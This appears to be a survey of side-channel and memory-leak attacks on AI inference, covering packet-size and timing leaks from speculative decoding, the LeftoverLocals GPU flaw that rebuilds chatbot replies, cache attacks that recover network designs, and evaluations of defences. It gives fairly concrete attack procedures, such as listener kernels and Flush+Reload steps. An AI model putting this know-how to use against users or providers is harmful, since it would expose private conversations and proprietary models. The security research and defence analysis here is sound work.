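Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes instead of timing. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of questions, and took 50 from a public dataset, such as what causes shingles or who is most at risk of diabetes. They tested four forms of speculative decoding that draft in different ways:

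- REST looks up the latest words in a store of existing text and proposes what came next there.
- LADE reuses short sequences that the model produced earlier.
- BiLD uses a separate small model.
- EAGLE predicts the main model's internal state and derives the next tokens from it.

The attacker asks each question up to 30 times in advance, records the packet sizes and trains a classifier on them. The researchers tested the classifier on five new replies to each question. The table gives its accuracy at two temperatures; a higher temperature makes the wording more random.

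| Scheme | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 2% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% | 2% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% | 2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% | 2% |

The 95.2% for BiLD seems to come from a second set of 50 questions, which all began "What are the symptoms of". The attack worked about as well or better on that set, so it doesn't depend on differences in the questions' phrasing. Wei and colleagues conclude that the packet pattern reflects the meaning of the conversation. But at low temperature a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so a classifier could recognise a reply it had seen before without detecting its meaning.

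Their other tests support this more cautious reading. When the victim asked the same 50 questions in different words, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. The researchers also trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the one the victim asked about. It was right 23–25% of the time for LADE and BiLD and 35–36% for REST, compared with 6% for random guessing. Some information about the subject leaks, but the headline figures greatly overstate how much.

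Using a closed set of 50 questions also avoids the hardest part of spying on open conversation, which is recognizing when a message isn't on the list. The classifier always outputs one of the 50, even if the victim asked about something else. If only 1 message in 1,000 were on the list, it would label the other 999 as medical questions too, unless the attacker found a way to reject poor matches. The tests included no unrelated questions, so they don't measure how many false alarms would remain. The results apply best to services that handle a limited set of questions, such as a clinic's symptom checker.

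Packet sizes depend on both the number of tokens and the length of each one. Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same size to isolate the effect of the number. At temperature 0.3, accuracy was still about 80% for BiLD and 40–50% for LADE. Padding therefore hides the token lengths that Weiss and colleagues had exploited, but it isn't enough if the server uses speculative decoding.

The EAGLE figures come from a more realistic test with vLLM on a rented cloud server, more than 1,500 miles from the user. Packet sizes gave 77.6% accuracy at temperature 0.3, and arrival times gave 14.4%. When the researchers simulated a busy server, the accuracy from arrival times fell to 6.4%. The accuracy they report for packet sizes is exactly the same on a busy server as on an idle one, presumably because they assumed that load wouldn't affect sizes. That assumption may be wrong, because they had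 made vLLM send each token separately, as ChatGPT did, and added together packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Irregular delays could disrupt that grouping.

The low score for timing doesn't contradict Carlini and Nasr. Their best results on commercial services came from choosing between two prompts, which is much easier than choosing among 50.

### Leaking the text used for guessing

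REST can also leak its store of text to an ordinary user. When several tokens arrive together, the user knows that at least some of them came from the store. Wei and colleagues had the model write a lot of text and collected the sequences that arrived in groups. They extracted more than 25 tokens a second from the store.

Asking for random paragraphs recovered about 70,000 different sequences in three hours. Asking for paragraphs full of common English words recovered 190,000, and asking the model to continue sequences that had already leaked recovered 200,000. Many of these sequences were probably ordinary phrases that reveal little, and the count doesn't separate them from private details. The store in this test held 120,000 public chatbot conversations, but a company might fill its store with its own documents or its customers' chats. The researchers recommend using only public text for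 such a store and removing personal information from it.

They could also work out LADE's settings, which a company might want to keep secret. They asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times, an output that is easy to predict, and the largest number of tokens in any round showed the length of the sequences LADE stored.

### Newer ways of drafting

*Speculative Probing* (2026) describes two newer designs, EAGLE-3 and multi-token prediction. Both attach a small extra layer to the main model and draft tokens from its internal state. Multi-token prediction uses the last layer's state, while EAGLE-3 combines states from early, middle and late layers. The main model still accepts some guesses and rejects others, so the number of tokens per round depends on the text.

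Better drafting won't necessarily make this leak worse, because all rounds would look alike if the main model accepted nearly every guess. But REST's guesses were correct more often than those of LADE and BiLD, and REST was also the easiest to attack because its pattern changed so little when someone repeated a question.

In other recent systems, a small model on the user's device drafts text with access to private information, and a larger model in the cloud checks the drafts without access to that information. The drafts can still reveal it. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a test with a secret six-digit code planted on the device. The code never appeared in a final answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the device sent all six digits to the cloud in rejected drafts. That count excludes sessions in which only some of the digits leaked.

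Some of these systems also send the small model's probabilities to the cloud, and *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) shows that these can expose the private text too. In both cases the cloud provider receives the revealing data directly, so this is closer to a data leak than the packet patterns are.

### What the length of a reply gives away

A model that doesn't use speculative decoding still leaks information through its response time. Each token takes about the same time to generate, so the total time shows roughly how many tokens the reply contains. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) used this to infer the language of a translation and the result of a classification. Unlike attacks that need the size or timing of each token, this one works even if the service sends the whole reply at once.

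For translation, the attacker calculates two ratios:

token density = length of output in bytes / number of tokens

length ratio = length of output in bytes / length of input in bytes

Tokenizers split some languages into smaller pieces than others. If two translations are both 120 bytes long but one takes 20 tokens and the other 40, they average 6 and 3 bytes per token. The attacker sees the length of the encrypted response and uses the response time as a proxy for the token count.

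The researchers recorded these ratios for 1,000 sentences in each language, then tried to identify the target language of a user who made 50 requests. They ran three translation models on a server in Oregon and sent requests from Ohio. With 9 to 12 possible languages, average precision was between 75.8% and 83.2%. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models, but similar languages were harder to tell apart, and precision for Spanish was only 51.8% on one model.

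The attacker must know that all the requests come from the same user and have the same target language. When the attacker had exact token counts, precision on one of the models fell from 82.5% with 50 requests to 66.3% with ten and 48.0% with one. The language someone translates into can suggest their nationality or ethnicity, so even a partial result could matter.

For classification, the researchers asked models to choose one of two labels and explain the choice. Some models consistently wrote longer explanations for one label. Google's Gemma 2, for example, wrote more when it judged two arguments "not similar". Across 12 tasks, predicting the label from the number of tokens worked 63–67% of the time when the examples in the prompt had equally long explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Success rose by about 15% when the examples exaggerated the model's tendency to write more for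 one label.

A test on GPT-4o over the internet used examples of this more favourable kind and succeeded 74.7% of the time. The correlation between token count and total time was only 0.370 on OpenAI's service, compared with at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machine. The researchers suspected that network delays, competing requests and optimisations such as speculative decoding weakened it. They measured the service's speed with their own requests every minute to correct for changes in load.

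An attacker who runs a program on the same machine may not need to observe network traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that detects when another customer's model is generating text because its own memory reads slow down. The duration of the slowdown gives an estimate of the reply's length, and a very short reply may be a refusal. Length does not reveal refusals by models that respond to forbidden requests at full length.

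### Comparing the defences

In the table below, the figures for padding and grouping come from Wei and colleagues and show accuracy on the first set of 50 questions at temperature 0.8. The figures for constant pace come from Carlini and Nasr.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Added delay | Added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad every message to 1,024 bytes | Down to 2–3% | Little | Text takes up 230 times as much space |
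| Add a random 0–48 bytes | REST 100% to 27%, LADE 66% to 4%, BiLD 49% to 5% | Little | Text takes up 5–8 times as much space |
| Send tokens every 20 rounds | REST 100% to 52%, LADE 65% to 9%, BiLD 49% to 11% | Up to 20 rounds | None |
| Send one token every 80 milliseconds | Should remove the timing signal | 4–13 milliseconds per token | Under 10% |
| Send one token every 10 milliseconds | Should remove the timing signal | Almost none | 50–300% |

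The 230-fold increase from padding to a fixed size counts only the text, so the increase is smaller once the formatting around it is included. If each message already carried 150 bytes of formatting, as Claude's tokens did, the whole message would grow about eightfold. The 1,024-byte size also allows for systems that produce up to 128 tokens in a round, and a system that produces at most five could use much smaller messages. Padding of any size still leaves the timing of the messages visible.

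The drawback of grouping is that users wait between bursts of text. If a round takes 50 milliseconds and the server sends tokens every 20 rounds, a user sees new text once a second.

To keep a constant pace, the provider sends an empty message when no token is ready and holds tokens back when the model is ahead. The messages also have to be the same size, or their lengths will still leak information. The small delay in the table reflects how fast GPT-4o was in 2024. One token every 80 milliseconds is 12.5 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply would take 24 seconds. A model that generates 50 tokens a second could finish it in six. The provider therefore has to set a faster pace for a faster model and send more empty messages when the model slows down.

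None of these measures hides the length of a reply if the traffic stops when the reply ends. Zhang and colleagues suggest making every translation take as long as it would in the slowest language. They estimate this would add about 13% to the average time on two of their models and 93% on the third, which uses about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. The service would also have to pad the text by 67–108% on average.

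For classification, they tried asking for a 60-word explanation. This cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but on Gemma 2 the rate rose from 79.3% to 80.3%. Turning speculative decoding off would remove the pattern it creates, but the service would lose a speed-up that Wei and colleagues put at two to five times. Turning it off would probably also make the token count easier to work out from the total time.

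## LeftoverLocals: model output left behind in GPU memory

In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a program could reconstruct a chatbot's replies from data left in GPU memory. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same GPU as the model, without access to network traffic or an account with an AI service. Tyler Sorensen discovered the flaw in 2023 and called it LeftoverLocals. It is catalogued as CVE-2023-4969. Chip makers have released fixes since the tests in 2023 and early 2024, so a device originally listed as vulnerable may no longer be.

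### Why the data was still there

A GPU divides its arithmetic units into groups called compute units. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84 of them, while a phone's GPU may have eight. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) explain in *LeftoverLocals* that all compute units can use the GPU's large but slow main memory, called global memory. Each compute unit also has a small, fast local memory, typically of 16 to 64 KB. A GPU program has to copy data into local memory itself, whereas a processor cache fills automatically.

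Programmers use local memory for numbers that a calculation needs many times. To multiply two large tables of numbers, for example, a kernel (a small GPU program) can copy a square section of each into local memory, multiply the two sections, then load the next pair. This is much faster than going back to global memory for every number. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables like these, so parts of the model and of the user's data constantly pass through local memory.

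The contents of local memory are meant to be temporary. A kernel receives its local memory when it starts and has to copy any results to global memory before it ends. Reading local memory before writing to it is a programming error, and the standards don't define what the kernel will get. It might get zeros or meaningless values, but it shouldn't get another program's data. The specification for Vulkan, a widely used GPU programming standard, also requires GPU software to respect any operating system guarantee that programs can't see each other's memory.

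On the affected chips, nothing reliably cleared local memory between programs. GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, and the next may belong to a different program. If a photo app's kernel loads part of a picture into local memory and then ends, another app's kernel that runs next on the same memory can read that data before overwriting it.

Sorensen tested for this with two programs. A "writer" repeatedly filled local memory with a known value, such as 123. A "listener" repeatedly copied the contents of local memory to global memory, where the main processor could check for that value. The listener's GPU code can be under ten lines long and normally needs no special permissions. Sorensen and Khlaaf say they tested 11 devices from seven vendors, but their tables list 14 devices. The listener found the writer's value on eight of the 14.

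### Recovering a reply

In the main demonstration, the victim chatted with WizardLM 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on a Radeon RX 7900 XT. The model ran in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. The attacker's listener ran as a separate program on the same machine.

The card has 84 × 64 KB of local memory, or about 5.5 MB, and the listener could read about that much each time it ran. Across the model's 33 layers, that comes to about 181 MB (33 × 5.5 MB), the amount Sorensen and Khlaaf say is leaked per query. But a model goes through all its layers for every token it generates, so this figure seems to cover a single pass, and a long reply would expose the memory many more times.

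The attacker first has to identify the model. At each layer, the leftover data includes roughly 2.5 MB of the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, and another 2.5 MB of the data the layer is working on. Over 33 layers, the attacker gets about 80 MB of weights. That is at most about 2% of a model this size, but it should be enough to recognise the model among those that anyone can download. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed this step would be straightforward and did not report testing it.

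Once the attacker has downloaded the same model, they only need the data that enters its last layer. This layer calculates

y = W × x

where x is a list of numbers that represents the model's state after the earlier layers, W is a table of weights, and y contains a score for every token the model could produce next. In a 2024 talk, Sorensen (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, gave the size of W as 32,001 rows by 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. That is far too much to fit in local memory, but the attacker already has W from the downloaded model. The list x has only 4,096 numbers and does fit. It is also useful to keep there, because the calculation needs x again for each of the 32,001 rows.

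The listener reads x, and the attacker's computer multiplies it by W to get the same scores as the victim's model. The attacker uses these scores to identify the token, then waits for the next x. The reply appears on the attacker's screen as the model generates it.

To find x among the leftovers, the listener looked for a 4 KB block of numbers with zeros on both sides. This pattern identified the last layer nearly every time, though the attacker would probably have to adjust it for another model or GPU. (A size of 4 KB implies one byte per number. At the more usual four bytes, x would take up 16 KB, which still fits in one compute unit's local memory.)

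Sorensen and Khlaaf changed the victim's software for the demonstration. At this step, the version of llama.cpp they used stored partial results in local memory, rather than x itself, and added them up at the end. They replaced this routine with their own, which followed common advice for writing fast GPU code. They say that a more complex method could have recovered the same information from the original routine, but they didn't demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that the memory leaked and that a reply can be rebuilt from x, but not that the attack as published would have worked against an unmodified copy of llama.cpp.

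### Errors in the recovered text

Many of the errors came from the order in which the GPU ran the two programs' kernels. If the listener ran twice before the model produced another token, it read the same x again and repeated a word. If it didn't run immediately after the last layer, it missed that token, since later kernels can overwrite the data. It could also treat other data as x and output a junk word.

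Sometimes the listener recovered a slightly damaged x, which often produced a word related to the right one, because models tend to represent related words with similar numbers. In the published example, the attacker's text mistakenly contained "Facebook" in a passage that also involved names like Google and Amazon. Such an error is harder to notice than a junk word because the sentence still makes sense.

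Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the recovered text as very close to the original, and their example supports this, but they don't give an error rate. They also don't discuss chatbots that choose tokens with some randomness. With these chatbots, the attacker recovers each token's score but not which token was chosen, so picking the highest-scoring token would sometimes give a different word from the one the user saw.

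### What an attacker needs

The attacker has to run their own code on the victim's GPU while the model is generating text. They can do this with standard GPU programming tools such as OpenCL, Vulkan and Apple's Metal, which don't usually require administrator rights. The researchers' method for recovering a reply also requires the weights of the model's last layer, which are easy to get for open models but aren't public for commercial models such as ChatGPT. A private model could still leak data through local memory, but this method wouldn't turn that data into text.

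The flaw therefore mattered most to people who ran open models on their own or shared computers, often to keep their conversations private. The researchers found the leak on Linux servers with several users and on Windows and Mac desktops. Data also leaked between containers, which package programs separately but can share a GPU. A victim would probably not have noticed, because the listener barely slowed the machine and nothing recorded its reads.

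Phones were harder to attack because Sorensen and Khlaaf couldn't get a listener app to use the GPU in the background while another app was in the foreground. The attack worked when the two apps ran side by side, or when someone switched quickly from the victim's app to the attacker's. The researchers found no clear documentation of these limits, so they couldn't rule out other ways to attack phones.

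A malicious website probably couldn't use the flaw. WebGL, the older web graphics system, doesn't let pages use local memory. The newer WebGPU does, but it sets the memory to a known value first, and the researchers' test page found only zeros even on vulnerable devices. They warned that a bug in the software that adds this protection could still let an attacker bypass it.

Large cloud companies were also unlikely targets. Trail of Bits' original announcement, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), explains that Amazon and Microsoft usually give a customer a whole GPU. Where customers share one, the provider may use virtualisation that physically divides the chip, including its local memory. But Trail of Bits had no conclusive evidence, because cloud companies publish little about how their systems work, and smaller providers have a wide range of policies. AMD later listed fixes for leaks between virtual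 machines on two data-centre accelerators, the MI210 and MI300X, which suggests that virtualisation alone may not have been enough on those chips.

### How the vendors responded

On 8 September 2023, Trail of Bits reported the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps researchers and companies disclose security flaws. Trail of Bits planned to publish in December but waited until 16 January 2024 because some vendors asked for more time. The table shows the test results and what each GPU maker had said or done by then, except for AMD, whose fix came later.

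| GPU maker | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two desktop cards and a processor with a built-in GPU | Optional protection, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; the iPad also appeared fixed by 10 January 2024, but the MacBook didn't |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two Android phones | A firmware update for some devices, announced in January 2024 |
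| Imagination | No leak on the phone tested, but Google found one on other devices | Driver release 23.3, December 2023 |
| Nvidia | No leak on an RTX 4070 | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Arm | Leftover data on three devices, but not the test value | Said the data came from the same program |
| Intel | No leak on a small desktop computer | No reply to the researchers |

The tests covered only a few devices from each company, so a negative result doesn't rule out leaks on a company's other devices. The researchers found no leak on the one Imagination device they tested, but two days before publication they learned from Google that other Imagination devices were affected. The result for Arm also relies partly on the company's own analysis. Arm said the listener had picked up memory that its own process had used earlier, according to a copy of CERT's notice on Vulners, a database of security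 flaws.

Apple didn't respond until three days before publication. Two days after publication, neither Apple nor Qualcomm had provided a complete list of fixed devices, Crouse (2024) reported in *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*. Google planned to release protections for AMD and Qualcomm chips in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, on the day the flaw became public.

Microsoft said in the CERT notice that the behaviour is "by design" and that it had closed the case. Sorensen and Khlaaf, however, argue that the leak clearly violates the Vulkan specification. They add that no common security standard sets out how GPUs should handle sensitive data, and that buyers and developers had no standard test for leaks like this one.

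### AMD's optional protection

The obvious fix is to clear local memory whenever a kernel finishes, before any other kernel can run. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, already cleared local memory on AMD chips, but it did so with a separate kernel. A listener could get into the queue between the victim's kernel and the cleaning kernel and read the data first.

Developers could also make every kernel write zeros over its local memory before it ends, but the compiler may remove these writes because nothing reads the zeros. Much of the kernel code is also in specialised mathematical libraries that AI application developers rarely see or change.

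AMD instead created a new operating mode that stops different programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears leftover data between them, according to its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*. Both measures are probably necessary, because if two programs run at once, one can take over local memory that the other has just stopped using before anything clears it. On Linux, the mode clears local memory and registers (tiny stores for the values a program is currently using), as the driver's maintainer explains in Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*.

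The mode is off until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down machines where several programs would otherwise share the GPU, and the slowdown depends on the number of programs. The Linux kernel documentation describes the effect on performance as significant. Computers that people use one at a time have another option that affects performance less. The system can clear the memory when a user logs out, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*. This protects that user from the next one, but not from a malicious program running during the same session.

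AMD had planned to release the mode in March 2024 but began in May, starting with data-centre products. For ordinary graphics cards, it released a Linux driver on 21 May 2025 and a Windows driver for the newer RX 7000 and 9000 series on 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after the flaw became public.

It is less clear whether drivers are available for older cards. AMD last revised the bulletin in July 2025, when it gave October 2025 as the target date for Windows drivers for several older series. A second bulletin, on a related flaw that the same mode addresses, was revised in February 2026 but still lists the October 2025 target for the RX 5000 and 6000 series. AMD may have released these drivers without updating its tables. Even with the right driver, a card remains exposed unless someone has turned the mode on.

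Other public trackers are even less up to date. Ubuntu's status page, *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), lists the Linux distribution's firmware package as vulnerable in every release shown, with the fix deferred. The page dates from July 2024, and according to a note on it, the developers linked the flaw to that package provisionally because they didn't know how AMD would deliver the fix.

### A failure to clear memory

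LeftoverLocals is a failure of access protection, in which the hardware lets one program read another's memory. Because the listener reads the victim's actual data, it isn't a side channel in the strict sense. The listener then performs the same calculation as the victim's model, so the only guesswork is in finding the right data and, in some cases, allowing for random word choice.

Clearing local memory at the right moment removes the LeftoverLocals leak completely, whereas padding and token batching often leave some information in the traffic. Clearing memory does not prevent leaks that arise when different customers' programs slow each other down on a shared GPU.

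Researchers had known for about a decade that GPUs could leave data behind. Sorensen and Khlaaf cite a 2014 study of the problem on virtual machines by Maurice and colleagues, and *CUDA Leaks*, a 2016 paper by Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani. These studies found that Nvidia GPUs leaked data between programs through several types of memory, including local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this earlier attention is one reason they found no leak on Nvidia's chips. Other researchers had recovered parts of web pages and images from GPUs. LeftoverLocals added evidence that the problem affected several other vendors and could expose conversations with a language model.

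### Similar flaws since 2024

More cases of uncleared memory on AMD chips have since been reported. *Whispering Pixels*, by Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin, describes how to read leftover image data from a GPU's registers. AMD responded in *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, first published in August 2024. The flaw is CVE-2024-21969, and AMD addresses it with the same optional mode.

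In February 2025, AMD disclosed in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* that its Linux drivers didn't properly clear global memory, so a malicious program could read what another had left there. Sorensen was among those who reported the flaw, CVE-2024-36353. A GPU normally keeps a model's weights and KV cache in global memory, so leftovers there could be far larger than the 5.5 MB in local memory. However, the bulletin doesn't describe an attack on a language model, and AMD believes that products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, weren't affected. The fix arrived in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel, and the bulletin doesn't say that an administrator has to switch it on.

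In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that GPU firmware hadn't properly cleaned up registers shared between virtual machines. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could potentially access these registers from another. Cloud customers often have such rights on the virtual machines they rent. AMD found the flaw itself, rated its severity 4.6 out of 10, and had already released fixes for the affected accelerators, including the MI300X, in June 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026), a public database entry for the flaw, classifies it as "Incomplete Cleanup", which also describes LeftoverLocals.

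## Recovering a model's design from processor caches and emissions

An attacker who runs a program on the same processor as a model can learn about the model without seeing any user's text. The usual target is the model's design, or architecture, and the weights are harder to recover. Researchers have used processor caches to recover designs since 2018, and have recovered some weights from the electromagnetic emissions of small chips.

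### Why a design is worth stealing

Developers often find a good design by training many candidates and comparing the results, which can take a lot of computation. A competitor who learns the final design can skip that search but still has to train the model.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) explains that knowing a model's design also helps with other attacks. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends the victim's model many inputs and trains a copy on the answers. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. One method is to train several networks with the victim's design and compare how they respond to data they were and weren't trained on. An attacker who doesn't know the design would have to repeat the training for every plausible design.

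### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Two classic techniques infer what another program is doing by timing access to a processor cache. One of them, Flush+Reload, works when the attacker and the victim share memory. Operating systems can save space by keeping one copy of identical data, so two programs that use the same mathematical library may read the same copy.

1. The attacker picks an instruction inside a library routine they want to monitor.
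2. They use a special processor command to remove that instruction from the cache.
3. They wait briefly while the victim runs.
4. They read the instruction again and time it. A fast read means that the victim ran the routine in the meantime and brought the instruction back into the cache.

Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. It relies on the cache restricting each piece of data to a small group of places, called a set.

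1. The attacker finds addresses in their own memory that compete for the same set as the victim's instruction.
2. They fill the set with their own data.
3. They wait briefly while the victim runs.
4. They read their data again and time it. A slow read suggests that the victim ran the routine and pushed some of the attacker's data out.

In tests by Yan and colleagues, the reads that revealed activity took under 75 processor cycles in Flush+Reload and over 500 in Prime+Probe.

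Prime+Probe is the more practical of the two because most cloud providers turn off memory sharing between customers for security. But it is noisier, partly because the cache doesn't always evict the data the attacker expects. Yan and colleagues filtered out much of the noise by looking for long runs of slow reads at regular intervals, since the routines they monitored contain loops that repeatedly use the same instruction.

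### How Cache Telepathy measures a layer

Yan and colleagues released the first version of Cache Telepathy in August 2018 and presented the final version at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. They attacked networks that ran on an ordinary processor and used convolutional layers. These layers, which are common in image recognition, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image.

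Software usually turns the whole layer into one multiplication of two tables of numbers, or matrices. One matrix has m rows and k columns, and the other has k rows and n columns. The three sizes describe the layer:

- n is the number of filters.
- k is the number of values each filter covers, which equals the filter's width squared times the number of filters in the previous layer.
- m is the number of positions at which the layer applies each filter.

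Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so math libraries process them in blocks. OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 along m and 256 along k on the researchers' machine. It calls `itcopy` to copy each block of the first matrix into a buffer and `oncopy` to copy the second matrix in strips of up to 24 columns. If the blocks don't divide a matrix evenly, the library makes the last two blocks equal in size and smaller than the rest. Anyone can find these details in its open-source code.

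The attacker monitors one instruction in each routine. For each block along k, the library calls `itcopy` once, then calls `oncopy` for every strip of columns, then calls `itcopy` for each remaining block along m. Suppose the attacker sees this pattern three times, with 6 calls to `oncopy` and 25 to `itcopy` each time. They can then work out the layer's size:

- **Filters.** Six strips of up to 24 columns make n between 121 and 144. Designers often choose multiples of 64, so the layer probably has 128 filters.
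- **Filter size.** The first pattern covers a full block of 256 along k. If the last two patterns each take 62.5% as long, they cover 160 each, and k = 256 + 2 × 160 = 576. If the previous layer had 64 filters, then 576 / 64 = 9, so each filter is 3 × 3.
- **Positions.** Of the 25 blocks along m, 23 are full. If the last two each take 75% as long, then m = 23 × 512 + 2 × 384 = 12,544, or 112 × 112.

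These are the dimensions of a real layer in VGG-16, one of the two networks that Yan and colleagues attacked. Actual timings are less exact. For a layer in the other network, ResNet-50, the team measured m as 3,072 when the true value was 3,136.

The attack gives only a range when m or k is no more than twice its block size, but the rest of the network can narrow that range. In one ResNet-50 layer, cache measurements only placed k between 68 and 384. The attacker had measured about 118 filters in the previous layer, and k has to be that number times the square of the filter width. A width of 2 would make k about 472, which is too large, so the filters must be 1 × 1.

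Each multiplication corresponds to a layer, so counting them gives the number of layers, although a convolutional network that processes several inputs together repeats the multiplication for each input. ResNet also has shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. This addition causes a longer pause before the next multiplication. The two outputs must have the same dimensions, which helps the attacker work out where the shortcut begins.

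### How many designs remained

Yan and colleagues tested OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL, a closed-source library whose block sizes they worked out by experiment. The table shows how many candidate designs the attacker still had to consider.

| Attack and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No cache attack | Over 5.4 × 10¹² | Over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
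| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last result is poor because MKL handles small matrices differently, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to follow what it did.

The numbers in the first row depend heavily on what the researchers counted. They allowed 352 options for each convolutional layer (32 possible filter counts times 11 filter sizes) and counted only the five distinct layers of VGG-16, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², designs. The 2018 version started from more than 10³⁵ designs, roughly the number you get by counting all 16 layers. Both versions ended with 16 candidates.

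The number of remaining candidates matters more, because the attacker has to train a network for each one. Assuming each takes two days on a GPU that costs $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues estimated about $2,000 for the 16 VGG candidates, $74,000 for 512 ResNet candidates and $884,000 for 6,144. Even some of the successful attacks would therefore have been expensive to exploit.

The attacker's and victim's programs ran under the same operating system on a four-core workstation, with the victim's network limited to a single thread. In a cloud, the attacker would first have to get a program onto the victim's processor. VGG and ResNet are public designs, so the researchers could check their answers but didn't recover anything secret.

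Changing the library isn't a good defence, because it gets its speed from working in blocks. Dividing the cache between programs would block the attack, and Intel already offered a way to do this on some processors.

### What other attacks could see

DeepRecon, another cache attack from 2018, recovers less detail. It monitors function calls in the software that runs the network, as Hong and colleagues describe in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). According to Yan and colleagues, this reveals the number and types of layers but not details such as filter size. In *GANRED* (2020), Liu and Srivastava went further than Cache Telepathy, claiming to find the exact structure using Prime+Probe, with effort that grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

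Leaky DNN (2020) attacked networks on GPUs with a spy program that took turns with the victim on the same chip. The attack inferred the network's layers and their settings from the GPU's performance counters, which showed how the victim's work had affected the spy's. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer GPUs often disable these counters or reserve them for administrators, so the method is now less practical.

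DeepSniffer (2020) used a trained model to guess the target model's sequence of layers from the volume of data moving to and from the GPU's memory, which an attacker can observe by tapping the connection. According to a comparison of earlier attacks in *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), DeepSniffer recovered how the layers fit together but not their detailed settings.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports a strong correlation between a GPU's magnetic field and the steps of the network it is running, and describes a program that searches for layer sizes consistent with the signal and with each other. An attacker can also distinguish types of layers by their power use and emissions, because each type performs different computations. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes repeated peaks for convolutions and sharp spikes for ReLU,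 a common activation function. It adds that layers are harder to count on hardware that runs many operations in parallel.

### How much a stolen design is worth now

Cache Telepathy targeted CPUs because many companies used them to run neural networks at the time. Large language models now run mostly on GPUs and similar chips, where an attack on the CPU cache would not reveal the matrix multiplications. The same techniques still apply to smaller models on personal computers, where *I Know What You Said* (2025) uses them to recover a model's text instead of its design.

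An attacker also has less to learn from the design of a typical language model. Many developers publish their designs, and most language models are transformers, which stack many nearly identical layers, so a few settings, such as the number and width of the layers, describe much of the structure. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the most downloaded transformers share the same basic settings. Companies that keep their best models private may still have useful details to protect, but an attacker who learned only the number and width of the layers would still lack the training data, the training methods and the weights.

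Some of those details can leak without a side channel. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered a layer of OpenAI models, and the models' width, using only the company's API.

### Transformers on a shared GPU

Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that a GPU's power and temperature sensors can reveal which transformer it is running. On many systems, any user can read these sensors with Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. When a provider divides one GPU between customers, the readings still cover the whole chip, so one customer can see the effect of another's work.

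The sensors gave about seven readings a second, far too few to follow individual layers in a fast model. The attack instead used the overall pattern of readings over two minutes of continuous work, because larger models draw more power and heat the chip faster. The researchers collected 100 recordings of each model on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, and trained a classifier on most of them.

The classifier identified which family each of eight public language models belonged to with 89% accuracy on average. Within two of the families, it always identified the exact version. It identified families about as accurately when another program was also using the GPU.

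The classifier chose from models in its training data, so it couldn't work out an unfamiliar design. The largest of these models had about 3 billion parameters, while large commercial models may have hundreds of billions and run across several GPUs.

The researchers also used the recovered details to build substitutes for two public image models. They altered images to fool the substitutes, and the same images fooled the original models about 93% of the time. But they report no comparison with substitutes that had the wrong design, so the result doesn't show how much knowing the design helped.

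Nvidia told the researchers that providers should turn off these readings in sensitive settings, including on GPUs divided between customers. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend letting only administrators read the sensors.

### Reading a commercial AI chip layer by layer

The most complete recovery of model designs so far comes from Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University. They recorded the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs AI models inside devices, and recovered the layer settings of networks such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 with 99.91% accuracy.

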